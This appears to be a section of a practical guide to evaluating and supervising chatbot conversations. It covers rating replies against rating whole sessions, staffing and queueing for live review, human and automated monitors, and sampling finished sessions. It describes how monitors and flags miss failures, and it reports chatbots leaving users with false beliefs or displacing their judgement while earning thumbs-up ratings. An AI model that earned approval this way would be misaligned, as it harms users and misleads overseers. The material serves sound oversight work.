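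Lost constraints are easiest to see in programming, because tests can check old requirements after every change. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models on 542 tasks of eight turns each. Depending on the model, the code lost behaviour that had been correct earlier in 40 to 73% of tasks, and later turns rarely restored it. A reviewer who checks only whether the latest reply added the requested feature would miss many of these losses. *FronTalk* (2026), a test of building web pages through conversation, found the same kind of forgetting in most models, including some that otherwise handled long conversations well.

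Chatbots that look things up before answering can also fail at the search step. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested ten models on questions that needed facts from several documents. When the user gave the question in pieces, answer quality fell by 11.7% on average if the system searched with all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% if it searched with only the latest message. Sometimes the search missed the right document, and sometimes the model had the evidence but failed to combine it. A reviewer needs to see the search results to tell which happened.

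Reply ratings can show a decline in quality if someone rates the later replies. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test built from real patients' questions and follow-ups, scored each answer from 0 to 100. GPT-5 averaged 75.2 on first answers and 59.0 by the third, and Claude Haiku fell 25 points from 72.3. Follow-up questions may be harder, but a clinic that checked only first answers would overrate either model.

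Researchers disagree about what causes the drop. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes it to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret them, rather than to a lack of ability. If that is right, reviewers should look most closely at the early turns, where the model settles on an interpretation of what the user wants.

### When people rate replies and sessions

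Several experiments have compared the two kinds of rating directly, although the best known used chatbots that are now obsolete. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, had crowdworkers make small talk with chatbots while playing a character. Each side spoke six times. The researchers compared five ways of rating:

- choosing between two models' replies at every turn, during the chat
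- choosing between two finished chats that people had held with different models
- choosing between two finished chats in which each model had talked to itself
- marking each reply from a single model, during the chat
- scoring a single model from 1 to 5 at the end

They tested these methods by comparing BlenderBot 3B, which they expected to be better, with three other models: a version that gave shorter replies, a much smaller model, and a model without training on dialogue. The table shows how often BlenderBot 3B won when the question was which model people would prefer to talk to. A 50% win rate means the method didn't distinguish between the two models.

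| BlenderBot 3B against | Choice at each reply | Choice between people's chats | Choice between self-chats | Marks for each reply | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version with shorter replies | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
| Much smaller model | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| Model without dialogue training | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |

No method was best for every comparison. Choosing between models at each reply worked far better than the other methods when one model had no dialogue training and its replies often made little sense in context. When asked which model sounded more human, people choosing at each reply picked the dialogue-trained model 93% of the time, compared with 54% for people comparing finished chats. Smith and colleagues suggest that nonsense is obvious to someone in the middle of a conversation and easier to miss for someone reading it afterwards.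 Differences in length were easiest to see with two conversations side by side, and the slight advantage over the smaller model was clearest in whole-session judgements.

Part of the 93% comes from how the researchers counted. BlenderBot 3B won 82% of the choices when they averaged over all replies except the first. When they counted each conversation as a win for the model that had won more of its replies, the same ratings gave 93%. They chose the counting rules that separated the models best. Three pairs of models are also too few to show which method suits which kind of difference.

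In the same experiment, ratings of later replies predicted the final score better than ratings of early ones did. Smith and colleagues call this a possible recency bias. Its effect can be large. Suppose the six replies in one session score 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5, and those in another get the same scores in reverse order. Both sessions average 3.5. If a rater weights the first reply by one, the second by two and so on up to six, the improving session scores 4.1 and the worsening one 2.9.

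Some of that weighting may be justified, since the last replies usually determine whether the user leaves with what they needed. It is less fair when a friendly goodbye raises the score despite a wrong answer in the middle. A reviewer can guard against this by noting problems while reading, before scoring the session.

Two Amazon studies compared outsiders' ratings of conversations with ratings from the users themselves, who had chatted aloud with a social chatbot on Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Annotators read 687 transcripts, marked every reply as appropriate or not, and scored each conversation from 1 to 5. Users had given their own score at the end of the conversation. In *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2021), the average of the reply marks correlated reasonably well with the annotators' session scores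 but not with the users' scores. Later turns again had more effect.

The follow-up, *What is wrong with you?* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2022), reports a correlation between average reply marks and session scores of 0.50 for annotators and 0.16 for users, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Squaring these figures shows that reply marks account for 25% of the variation in session scores for annotators and under 3% for users.

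Ghazarian and colleagues offer some reasons. Annotators could reread the conversation but could not hear the user's tone of voice, while users had only heard the conversation and may have forgotten parts. The 0.50 may also make reply ratings look better than they are, because annotators gave both kinds of score to the same transcripts. How positive users sounded during the conversation correlated better with their own scores, at 0.38. That measure used the sound of their voices. The researchers had trouble with text alone, where a plain "no" in answer to a question registered as displeasure.

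Users' opinions of current chatbots remain hard to predict from a transcript. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to build automated evaluators that judge whole conversations. Students chatted with six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and rated them on ten points such as empathy, trustworthiness, relevance and overall quality. The best evaluator's correlation with the students' ratings averaged 0.17 over the ten points if minus signs are ignored, and about 0.12 if they are kept.

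The same evaluator reached 0.38 for overall quality but −0.11 for trust. All the evaluators ranked the chatbot from Mistral, a French AI company, much higher than the students did. The test had only 120 conversations. Its rules allowed only small models, with fewer than 13 billion parameters, so a large current model might do better. Still, a team shouldn't assume that an automated session score matches its users' opinion until it compares the two.

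### What a user's own rating can measure

User ratings are an imperfect measure of goal alignment. Users know what they wanted when they opened the chat and, once they try the advice, whether it worked. Reviewers can't see either of these things. But users usually give their ratings as the conversation ends, before they have tried the advice, and they may not recognise a wrong answer. They may also mark down a chatbot for following a rule, such as one that sends large bank transfers to a human agent.

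Few users leave a rating, and those who do are not typical. Suppose 800 of 1,000 sessions succeed and 200 fail, but 80 of the users whose sessions failed don't realise it. If 5% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied users leave a rating, the team receives 44 thumbs up and 24 thumbs down, so 65% of ratings are positive even though 80% of sessions succeeded. Four of the 80 unnoticed failures receive a thumbs up and none receives a thumbs down, so the team would not find them by reading every complaint.

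The best evidence that users can approve of conversations that serve them badly comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic-led study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot. The study measured how often conversations had "disempowerment potential", meaning they could leave users with false beliefs, make moral judgements on their behalf, or take over decisions that depend on their values. Over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, users in one pattern asked for word-for-word messages to send to romantic partners, and appeared to send them almost unchanged. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which risked distorting the user's picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

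Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumb up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds. When there were signs that the harm had actually happened, approval was still above average if users had come to believe something false, but well below average if the chatbot's judgements or scripts had displaced their own. Many users in the second group expressed regret, including one who wrote of a message the chatbot had drafted, "it wasn't me".

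A thumbs-down can reveal harm that users have noticed by the time they rate, but users who have come to believe something false won't have noticed the harm and may be grateful.

The study's ratings covered whole conversations, so a thumbs-up may have been for a useful recipe earlier in the chat. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who rate conversations also differ from those who don't, and the researchers could not see anyone's next conversation.

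A harder objection is that a reviewer who overrules a satisfied user is guessing too. Someone who asks for a script and gets a good one has what they asked for, and Sharma and colleagues accept that people may sometimes want to defer to a chatbot and that this need not harm them. The reviewer has a stronger case when the transcript contains something to check, such as a false claim the user has accepted, or an earlier message in which the user wanted the opposite. Without that, the user's rating deserves more weight than the reviewer's idea of what is good for them. A team should still record user ratings and reviewer judgments separately, because training a chatbot to earn thumbs up could teach it to produce more conversations that satisfy users but that reviewers would mark down.

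### Questions for replies and sessions

A rubric for goals and quality should be short. Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*, warn that each extra question adds cost and makes the rater's job harder. They also expected that as chatbots improved, evaluators would focus less on fluency and more on coherence over long conversations. The list below omits fluency, as well as safety, which needs separate checks.

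| What to judge | Question |
|---|---|
| The reply, with earlier turns in view | Are its facts and calculations correct? |
| | Does it deal with the user's latest message, in a language and at a level that suit them? |
| | If something important is missing, does it ask or state what it is assuming? |
| The session | What did the user come for, and did they have it by the end? |
| | Does the real outcome, such as the order or refund, match what the chatbot told the user? |
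| | How often did the user have to repeat or correct something? |
| Both | Does the final answer respect every limit the user set, and if not, which reply first broke one? |
| | Did the chatbot make a wrong assumption, and did it ever go back to it? |
| | If a reply was wrong, did the chatbot correct it before the user relied on it? |

The last three need both levels because the reviewer has to find a particular reply and know what came before or after it. For the customer with the roaming charge, most of the reply questions get a good answer, but the first session question gets a clear no. To answer the question about assumptions, the reviewer then goes back to the first reply, where the chatbot assumed she wanted a cheaper plan.

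If each message is a separate job, as in the translation test, the three reply questions and a check of the outcome will cover most of what reviewers need to assess. Reviewing a chatbot that helps people plan a trip or write a program requires all nine questions and enough time to read the conversation from the first message.

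## Setting up live intervention

Designs for live intervention range from a person approving every reply to an automated monitor that calls a person only when it flags a problem. Stricter designs stop more errors from reaching users, but users wait longer or the service needs more staff.

### Approving every reply before the user sees it

With pre-send approval, the user waits at every turn while a reviewer reads and approves the draft. If each review takes 20 seconds, a conversation of 12 replies takes four minutes longer, and more if the reviewer is busy.

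The reviewer is often busy. In the trial of Mo, Lizée and colleagues measured a median wait of 4.8 minutes for a reply when patients wrote only to doctors, and 0.2 minutes when the service offered them Mo. Patients probably spent much of those 4.8 minutes waiting for a doctor to become free, and that part of the wait would be just as long if the doctor only had to approve Mo's draft.

A service can require approval only for replies that automated checks hold back, as Jerry and colleagues' system for medication instructions does. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement for ASHABot, a WhatsApp chatbot for community health workers in India. When the chatbot cannot answer a question, the question goes to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. Both arrangements save labour, but a wrong answer that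 isn't held back goes out without review.

### Holding all advice until a clinician has reviewed the session

Vedadi and colleagues' own system, g-AMIE, requires a physician to approve all advice before the patient sees it, without slowing the chat. It is a version of AMIE that interviews patients but must not offer them a diagnosis or treatment. A second model checks each draft reply for such advice and has up to three attempts to remove it. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. A physician reads and edits both, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. Vedadi and colleagues call this asynchronous oversight because the physician can do it hours after the chat. The physician is still a gate in Baum and Laux's terms, because the patient gets no advice without the physician's approval.

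In the test, actors played patients in 60 simulated cases, and physicians accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of them. The review took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. At that rate, a 20-minute consultation would become a 12-minute review, which is still a long time to check a finished draft. Physicians also found the work demanding, and g-AMIE's notes were long.

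The reviewers' edits did not clearly help. Other physicians compared the diagnoses before and after editing and found that the edits had improved them in 4 cases and made them worse in 13. These physicians approved of the reviewer's final decision in only half the cases, although that was more often than when human clinicians had done the interview under the same restriction. Reviewers did reliably remove statements that g-AMIE had made up. Vedadi and colleagues suspect that the usual standards for judging clinical notes, such as a preference for short ones, do not suit notes written by an AI. A signature on every message did not mean that the review had improved it. A service can check whether its own reviews help by having someone else rate a sample of drafts before and after editing, without telling them which is which.

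The design also depends on what counts as advice. Three raters who labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AI consultations agreed on 80% of them. In one borderline reply, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. A service needs written rules for such cases, because any advice the second model fails to detect reaches the patient unreviewed.

Holding back advice works for questions that can wait until the afternoon, but not for someone who wants to know whether to take a second dose now. The physicians in the study wanted a quicker way to contact the patient directly.

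### Checking replies after they are sent

Alan's figures for Mo give some idea of how often reviewers act in a post-send check. Over three weeks in autumn 2024, Mo sent 1,265 messages. Doctors rated 45 (3.6%) as poor and hid three, about one in 420. Lizée and colleagues report that the hidden messages caused no harm. Alan funded the study and employs most of its authors.

Alan's doctors have 15 minutes to check each message. Mo sent about four messages per conversation, and patients typically took about a minute to answer, so many chats were probably over within five or six minutes. A doctor who used the full 15 minutes would often see the first message after Mo had sent the last one. To intervene live, the reviewer needs a time limit shorter than the typical conversation, or at least shorter than the time a user takes to act on a reply.

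Alan also reduced the risk before any doctor reviewed a conversation. Mo turned away 41% of conversations because they concerned insurance or paperwork, or because the patient showed signs of mental distress. The launch took four months and had three stages. Mo was open only to employees at first, then to a small share of members under specially chosen doctors, and finally to half of all members, once every doctor on the service was trained. Each stage continued until Mo met set targets for safety and stability.

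*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports on a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, that enrolled 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Staff monitored the chatbot's replies and contacted participants when necessary. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate replies, such as medical advice, 13 times.

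Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that 106 of the participants used the chatbot and sent an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 27,600 in all. The 28 interventions therefore come to about one per 1,000 messages and one for every four users, although some users may have needed several. A service can use the rate per message to help estimate how much its staff will have to read, and the rate per user to help estimate how often they will have to contact someone.

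Problems that reviewers overlooked are missing from both trials' counts, so the true rates could be higher.

### Watching the whole chat with rules for stopping it

A silent observer leaves the conversation alone unless something goes wrong. Brodeur and colleagues tested this design in a primary care clinic at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from April to November 2025. Patients who had booked an urgent appointment chatted with the AI system AMIE up to five days beforehand. After taking the history, AMIE suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. A physician watched the shared screen with their camera and microphone off.

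Supervisors had to interrupt in any of four situations:

- they had an immediate concern that the patient would harm themselves or someone else
- the interaction with the AI caused the patient significant distress
- they saw a potential for clinical harm in the conversation
- the patient asked to end the session

The study began with ten patients and then paused, as planned. Staff read all the data, including the transcripts, to check that the supervision was working. They then resumed the study without changing the protocol.

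114 patients started a chat and 100 completed it. Supervisors did not stop any chat on the four grounds, but they made remarks to three patients. One remark clarified symptoms to rule out an emergency, and another explained when to seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's description of a past operation as upcoming.

The peer-reviewed version has since appeared in The Lancet, as Schaekermann (2026) announced in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats. Supervisors therefore intervened in between 3 and 6% of chats, but a service that logged only stops would have recorded no interventions.

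If none of 100 chats needs a stop, the true rate could still be about 3%, which would mean 300 stops a day in a service with 10,000 chats a day. When a proportion p of all chats needs a stop, the chance of seeing none in 100 is (1 − p)^100. With p at 3%, that chance is 0.97^100, or just under 5%, so the upper limit on the rate is about 3% by the usual 95% standard. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after n chats without a stop is 3 divided by n. A service would therefore need about 3,000 chats without a stop to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

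There is even less evidence for any one model. Brodeur and colleagues switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 chats because replies had become slow. Having no stops in 50 chats is compatible with a true stop rate of nearly 6%.

These limits also apply only to similar patients under similar conditions. The study excluded people who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint or needed emergency care. Two patients were still found to meet an exclusion criterion during the chat, because they wanted to discuss something other than the reason on their booking. Patients also knew that a physician was watching, which may have discouraged them from challenging AMIE with things they had read online. No patient needed to go to an emergency department, so the study could not test whether AMIE would send such a patient there.

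The main burden is the observer's time, since one physician has to follow one patient from start to finish. Screen sharing required a laptop or desktop computer, and supervisors had to help some patients with logins and permissions before the chat could begin. About 7% of those enrolled could not finish because of problems with their devices. Brodeur and colleagues consider the arrangement resource-intensive but a possible gold standard for safety. That seems fair for a first trial, but few services could sustain it permanently.

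### Letting a monitor call a person

Automated monitors let reviewers concentrate on a few conversations. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a pilot in which 8% of participants triggered a safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and did not need to contact anyone.

A two-hour delay is too long for live intervention if the chatbot keeps replying. A monitor can pause the chat, as in Scult and colleagues' therapy deployment. This prevents further harmful replies but leaves the user waiting, possibly in distress, so the pause message has to explain what will happen next and where to find urgent help.

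When a monitor sends no alerts, it is hard to know why. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* reports on a pilot in which the system could alert therapists to harmful replies but never did. The chatbot may have behaved well, or the monitor may have missed something, as the coffee chatbot's gate did. Staff can test the monitor by posing as a user in danger and seeing whether an alert arrives.

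### How many reviewers live review needs

Suppose a service handles 10,000 conversations a day with 12 replies each. At 20 seconds a reply, checking all 120,000 replies takes 667 hours. If each reviewer reads for seven hours a day, the service needs about 95 reviewers every day. If it runs all week and each person works five days, it needs to employ about 133.

Suppose that 0.1% of replies, or 120 a day, need action, which is close to the intervention rate in the Therabot trial. Suppose also that a monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.4% of the other replies.

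| | Replies a day | Flags a day |
|---|---|---|
| Need action | 120 | 108 |
| Need no action | 119,880 | 480 |
| Total | 120,000 | 588 |

About 18% of the flags are correct. Reading all of them at two minutes each takes just under 20 hours, or about three reviewers' work. This saves a great deal of reviewer time, but the monitor misses 12 replies a day that needed action, and no reviewer sees them.

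If only 0.01% of replies needed action, the same monitor would still raise about 490 flags a day, but only 2% would be right. If 0.1% of replies needed action and the false alarm rate were 0.1% instead of 0.4%, the monitor would raise 228 flags a day, and 47% would be right.

Three reviewers are enough only if flags arrive evenly, which they won't. Suppose flags come in at 49 an hour during the eight busiest hours, twice the average rate, and at about 12 an hour the rest of the time. A reviewer can handle 30 an hour. The table shows how long a flag waits, on average, before someone opens it during the busy hours. These waits come from a standard queueing formula, which assumes that flags arrive at random and that some take longer to read than others.

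| Reviewers on duty | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | No limit, as the backlog grows by 19 flags an hour |
| 2 | 4 minutes |
| 3 | 25 seconds |
| 4 | 5 seconds |

With three people on duty, each is busy only about half the time. A manager may be tempted to cut one, but the spare time is what keeps the wait short. Going from three to two makes the average wait nearly ten times as long. (Attention also fades in people who mostly wait, which is a separate problem.)

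One reviewer is enough for the quiet hours, with an average wait of about 80 seconds. Three reviewers for eight hours and one for the other 16 add up to 40 hours of work a day, which takes about six people rather than three. Adding a second reviewer during the quiet hours, so that one can take a break or handle a long case, raises the total to eight.

The next table compares the designs for the same service, assuming that reviewing a session before releasing advice takes 12 minutes and that each chat lasts 15 minutes and has one observer.

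| Design | What the user waits for | Reviewers a day |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-send approval | Every reply | 95 or more |
| Holding advice | The advice, perhaps for hours | 286 |
| Post-send check | Nothing | 95 |
| Silent observer | Nothing, unless the observer steps in | 357 |
| Monitor that pauses the chat | A reviewer, after a flag | 6 to 8 |

The 286 reviewers do some of the work that a clinic's doctors would otherwise do in consultations, while the other designs mostly add work. A clinic should therefore subtract the consultation time saved before comparing the designs.

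A service can use different designs for different conversations. It could have reviewers approve every reply that mentions a dose and rely on a monitor for the rest. If 2% of the 120,000 replies mentioned a dose, approving them would take about 13 hours a day and require two more reviewers.

### When to step in

A reviewer who sees a possible problem has to weigh the harm against the downside of interrupting. Let p be the chance that harm follows if nobody acts, H the harm that stepping in would avert, and C the downside of interrupting. Every interruption has the downside C, but it averts harm only when harm would have followed, so its average benefit is p × H. The reviewer should therefore step in when p × H is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C / H.

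Suppose the inconvenience of pausing a chat for two minutes counts as one unit of harm. If a customer relying on a wrong refund period counts as four units, a pause is justified when the chance of that harm is above 25%. If someone taking a dangerous dose counts as perhaps 200 units, the threshold is 0.5%. When 18% of a monitor's flags are right, a flag about a dose justifies pausing the chat before anyone has read it, but a person should read the conversation first if the flag is about a refund.

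H is the harm that the intervention can still avert, so it shrinks with time. If half of users have acted on a reply before the reviewer arrives, H falls by half and the threshold doubles. H also depends on what the reviewer does, since an unhelpful message averts very little harm even when the reviewer's suspicion is correct.

C depends on what the reviewer does. For the woman who gradually increased her dose of a sedative, suppose averting the harm is worth 100 units, asking her a question has a downside of 1, and taking over the chat has a downside of 20 because she may feel watched and leave. The reviewer should then ask when the chance of harm is above 1% and take over when it is above 20%. When she first mentions taking two tablets, a 5% chance is enough for the chatbot or a person to ask what her doctor said about the second one. By the time she is taking three and wants an early refill,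 taking over is easier to justify.

Waiting one more turn is better when the next message is likely to settle the matter and the user will not act on the last reply before then. Both conditions often hold for a misunderstanding about a phone bill, but rarely for a dangerous dose.

Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and sensible people may disagree about what 200 units means. The rule is most useful before launch, when a team can argue about the weights and turn them into a short list of instructions. AMIE's stop criteria are such a list. They require the supervisor to stop for an immediate concern about harm, without calculating anything.

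### Handing the conversation to a person

Intervening often means handing the conversation to a person, and the handoff can go wrong even when the decision to intervene was right. For example, if the chatbot hands over the phone customer with the unexplained roaming charge at her first message, an agent has to spend time collecting her account details. If it waits until she has changed her plan, the agent has two problems to fix. If the agent sees only the plan change, the customer has to explain the bill from the beginning.

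hamel.dev recommends recording why the handover happened, what information went with it, how long the user waited, what the person did and whether that person had enough context. A reviewer should also ask whether the handover was necessary. Sometimes the best improvement is to need fewer of them.

The AMIE study shows how easily context gets lost in a handover. The clinic sent each patient's doctor the transcript and a summary before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 cases where doctors completed a survey, they had no chance to read them. When doctors did read them, they found them helpful in 33 of 44 cases. The chat ran outside the clinic's record system, so staff had to store each transcript securely and then email it. A handover note is more likely to help if it appears in the software the recipient already has open.

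To keep the handover simple, Alan does not let Mo resume after a doctor takes over, so the patient does not have to wonder who is answering. When a doctor hides a message, the patient sees that it is hidden, but the doctor can still read it and correct what the patient may already have seen. Alan also ran Mo only between 9 am and 11 pm, when its doctors were on duty. A service that cannot staff nights can do the same, or limit the chatbot to low-risk topics until morning.

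Taking over conversations also requires more staff. In the staffing example, reviewers spend about 20 hours a day reading flags. If each of the 108 correct flags led to a 15-minute takeover, that would add 27 hours, or nearly four more reviewers. A reviewer who is talking to a user cannot open the next flag, so a service that expects many takeovers should assign the two jobs to different people.

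### Explaining a failure and preventing one

A test of AI supervisors suggests caution in choosing live reviewers based on how well they analyze finished conversations. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) compared how well models repair failures after the fact and while they are happening. The failures came from AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, in the simulated back office of an online shop. The agents issued refunds, handled product recalls and corrected stock levels.

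In the retrospective test, a model read a complete run, knew that it had failed, and chose one action to replace. The researchers restored the shop to the moment before that action, replaced the action and let the agent continue. In the live test, the supervisor followed the run in progress without knowing whether it would fail, and could replace one action just before the agent did something irreversible, such as sending a refund. Of the 87 live runs, 62 would have failed without intervention and 25 would have succeeded.

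A repair's score was the agent's success rate after the replacement minus its success rate when restarted from the same point with its original action. The subtraction matters because agents sometimes recover without help. When the researchers restarted failed runs at random points without changing anything, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. A service that counts every success after an intervention as a rescue will include cases where the agent would have recovered anyway.

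Four models took both tests on the same 62 failing runs.

| Model | Repair after the fact (points) | Repair while running (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best of 13 models at repairing failures afterwards, but the worst of the five live supervisors. It scored 14.5 points lower on the live test, the only statistically significant difference among the four models that took both tests. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that took only the live test, scored 43.5 on the failing runs.

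Sol intervened in all 62 failing runs and in only three of the 25 successful ones, so it did notice trouble. The failures more likely came from how and when it intervened. In 81% of its interventions in failing runs, it made the agent read a document or an order instead of correcting the action the agent was about to take. The other supervisors did this less than half the time. Sol also intervened early, in 40% of the runs before the step it later identified as the one to change. After an early reminder to read something, the agent still had to make the decision itself and could repeat its mistake.

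Canale and Soulis also subtracted five points for every intervention, whether or not it was needed. This penalty is C in the rule above. Sol's average of 30.6 points on 62 of the 87 runs comes to 21.8 points per run over all 87. Its 65 interventions lowered that by 3.7, to a net score of about 18. The leader, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had a net score of 29. The five supervisors ranked in the same order whether the penalty was zero or 20 points.

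The size of this gap is weak evidence of how large it would be for human reviewers, because the supervisors were models, the tasks involved no conversation with a user, and everything took place in one simulated shop. Only one model in four showed a clear gap, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did slightly better live, though not significantly. A human reviewer can also step in more than once and explain the problem in words, while these supervisors had a single action and could not message the agent.

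One difference between the tests does apply to people. Someone who reads a finished conversation often knows that it went badly and can look for the cause. A live reviewer doesn't know whether anything is wrong, and has to choose a moment when acting will still help, so it is reasonable to test live reviewers on live decisions. A trainer can show them old conversations one turn at a time, including plenty that ended well, and ask at each turn whether they would step in and what they would write. The trainer should score both false alarms and misses, and judge whether the proposed message would have changed what happened next.

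## Choosing which finished sessions to read

At five minutes a session, one person can read 84 sessions in a seven-hour day. A service with 10,000 sessions a day leaves nearly all of them unread, so what its reviewers learn depends on how it picks the few they read.

| Way of choosing | Good for | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Measuring how often failures happen | Rare failures, unless the sample is very large |
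| By automated flag | Finding bad sessions quickly | Failures the evaluator does not recognise |
| By user complaint | Failures that cost the user something, including ones the transcript does not show | Failures that users did not notice or report |
| By length | Gradual decline, repeated corrections, growing attachment | A wrong answer in a two-turn session |
| By topic | Subjects where mistakes do the most harm | Trouble in sessions filed under another subject |
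| After a system change | New faults | Old faults, and those that take weeks to appear |

Most services need a mixture of selection methods. In the therapy deployment that Scult and colleagues run, clinicians read safety events first. They also read a larger share of sessions that are unusually long or have low automated scores, plus a random sample of unflagged sessions as a baseline. Clinicians were less likely to find fault with a low-scoring session if the live safety monitor had already stepped in. A team short of time could therefore start with the low-scoring sessions in which the monitor did not step in.

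Users can signal trouble without complaining. hamel.dev's *Multi-Turn Chat Evals* describes a company whose chatbot collects feedback from employees about their colleagues. The company's team started by reviewing sessions in which users brushed the chatbot off by saying they had no feedback. The chatbot had collected nothing in these sessions, but few of the users would have bothered to complain.

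A team can read more long sessions than a random sample of sessions would include by picking turns at random and reading the session each turn came from. Suppose 900 sessions have 10 turns each and 100 have 100 turns each. The long sessions are 10% of the total but contain 10,000 of the 19,000 turns, so about 53% of the picks lead to a long session. To estimate the failure rate for all sessions from this sample, the team has to weight each session by one divided by its number of turns.

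Choosing by topic depends on how the service labels topics. The woman who gradually tripled her dose of a sedative began by asking for help with anxiety about meetings. If the service labeled her session based on her first message, it would be left out of a sample of sessions about medication.

After a system change, reviewers also need to read sessions from before the change, or they can't tell new faults from old ones. Small samples reveal only large changes. If 5% of sessions were bad before an update and 10% are bad afterwards, a team has to read about 430 from each period for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A new feature may also attract different users at first, which could account for some of the difference.

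### How many readings it takes to find a rare failure

If a share p of sessions contains a given failure, the chance that none of n randomly chosen sessions contains it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Share of sessions with the failure | Readings for a 95% chance of seeing one | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
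| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2,500 hours |

A failure in 0.1% of sessions happens about ten times a day in a service with 10,000 daily sessions. Reviewers who read 200 sessions at random would have an 18% chance of seeing at least one such failure. For a 95% chance, they would need to read 2,995 sessions. These figures assume that reviewers recognise the failure whenever they read it. If they recognise it four times out of five, they would need to read 3,744 sessions for the same 95% chance.

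Reading sessions at random is a poor way to find rare dangers, so services use flags for those, as OpenAI does for threats to harm others.

### What the flags miss

Suppose an automated evaluator flags 500 of 10,000 sessions. Reviewers read 200 flagged sessions and 200 unflagged ones, choosing at random within each pool.

| Pool | Sessions | Read | Bad among those read | Estimated bad in the pool |
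|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 200 | 40 (20%) | 100 |
| Unflagged | 9,500 | 200 | 10 (5%) | 475 |
| Both | 10,000 | 400 | 50 | 575 |

The estimated share of bad sessions is 575 out of 10,000, or 5.75%. This is called a stratified estimate because it weights each pool's rate by the pool's share of all sessions (0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 5%). Dividing the 50 bad sessions by the 400 readings would give 12.5%, more than twice as much, because flagged sessions make up half the readings but only 5% of all sessions.

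About 83% of the bad sessions (475 of 575) are in the unflagged pool. The flags still help reviewers find bad sessions, since a flagged session is four times as likely to be bad as an unflagged one. Scult and colleagues report about the same ratio for their flags. But flags with that ratio can still miss most of the failures, and a team that read only flagged sessions would never find out. Measuring what the flags miss requires a random sample of the unflagged sessions.

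The estimate is rough because it depends heavily on ten bad sessions. Its margin of error is about ±2.9 percentage points, nearly all of it from the unflagged pool. The conclusion about the flags is more reliable, because even if the true rate among unflagged sessions were half the estimate, that pool would still contain 70% of the bad sessions.

Reading 400 sessions at random from the whole service would reduce the margin of error to about 2.3 percentage points, but would find about 23 bad sessions instead of 50. A team looking for examples to learn from should read more flagged sessions, and a team tracking the failure rate should read more unflagged ones.

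### How well automated evaluators judge whole conversations

AI evaluators can agree well with experts overall and still miss some of the worst sessions. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians rate each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77. GPT-4o, using the same rubric, agreed with the clinicians' majority verdict at 0.81. But the four models tested as evaluators caught only 77 to 85% of the cases that the majority judged to have a high potential for harm. The researchers work at Spring Health, the company that developed the test.

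Even a better evaluator misses some dangerous sessions, and the fewer it misses, the harder it is to measure how many. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sessions are dangerous and an evaluator flags 80 of them. The other 20 are about 0.2% of the unflagged sessions, so reviewers would need to read about 1,500 randomly chosen unflagged sessions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

A high agreement figure may also come mostly from easy cases. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots in simulated conversations with teenagers and had clinicians check its evaluator, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 30 of the conversations. The evaluator matched the clinicians' majority on 91% of 612 judgements, each about one conversation and one safety criterion. Most of these judgements were about whether the criterion applied. In the 58 cases where the criterion did apply, agreement on how well the chatbot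 had done was 0.66 out of 1.

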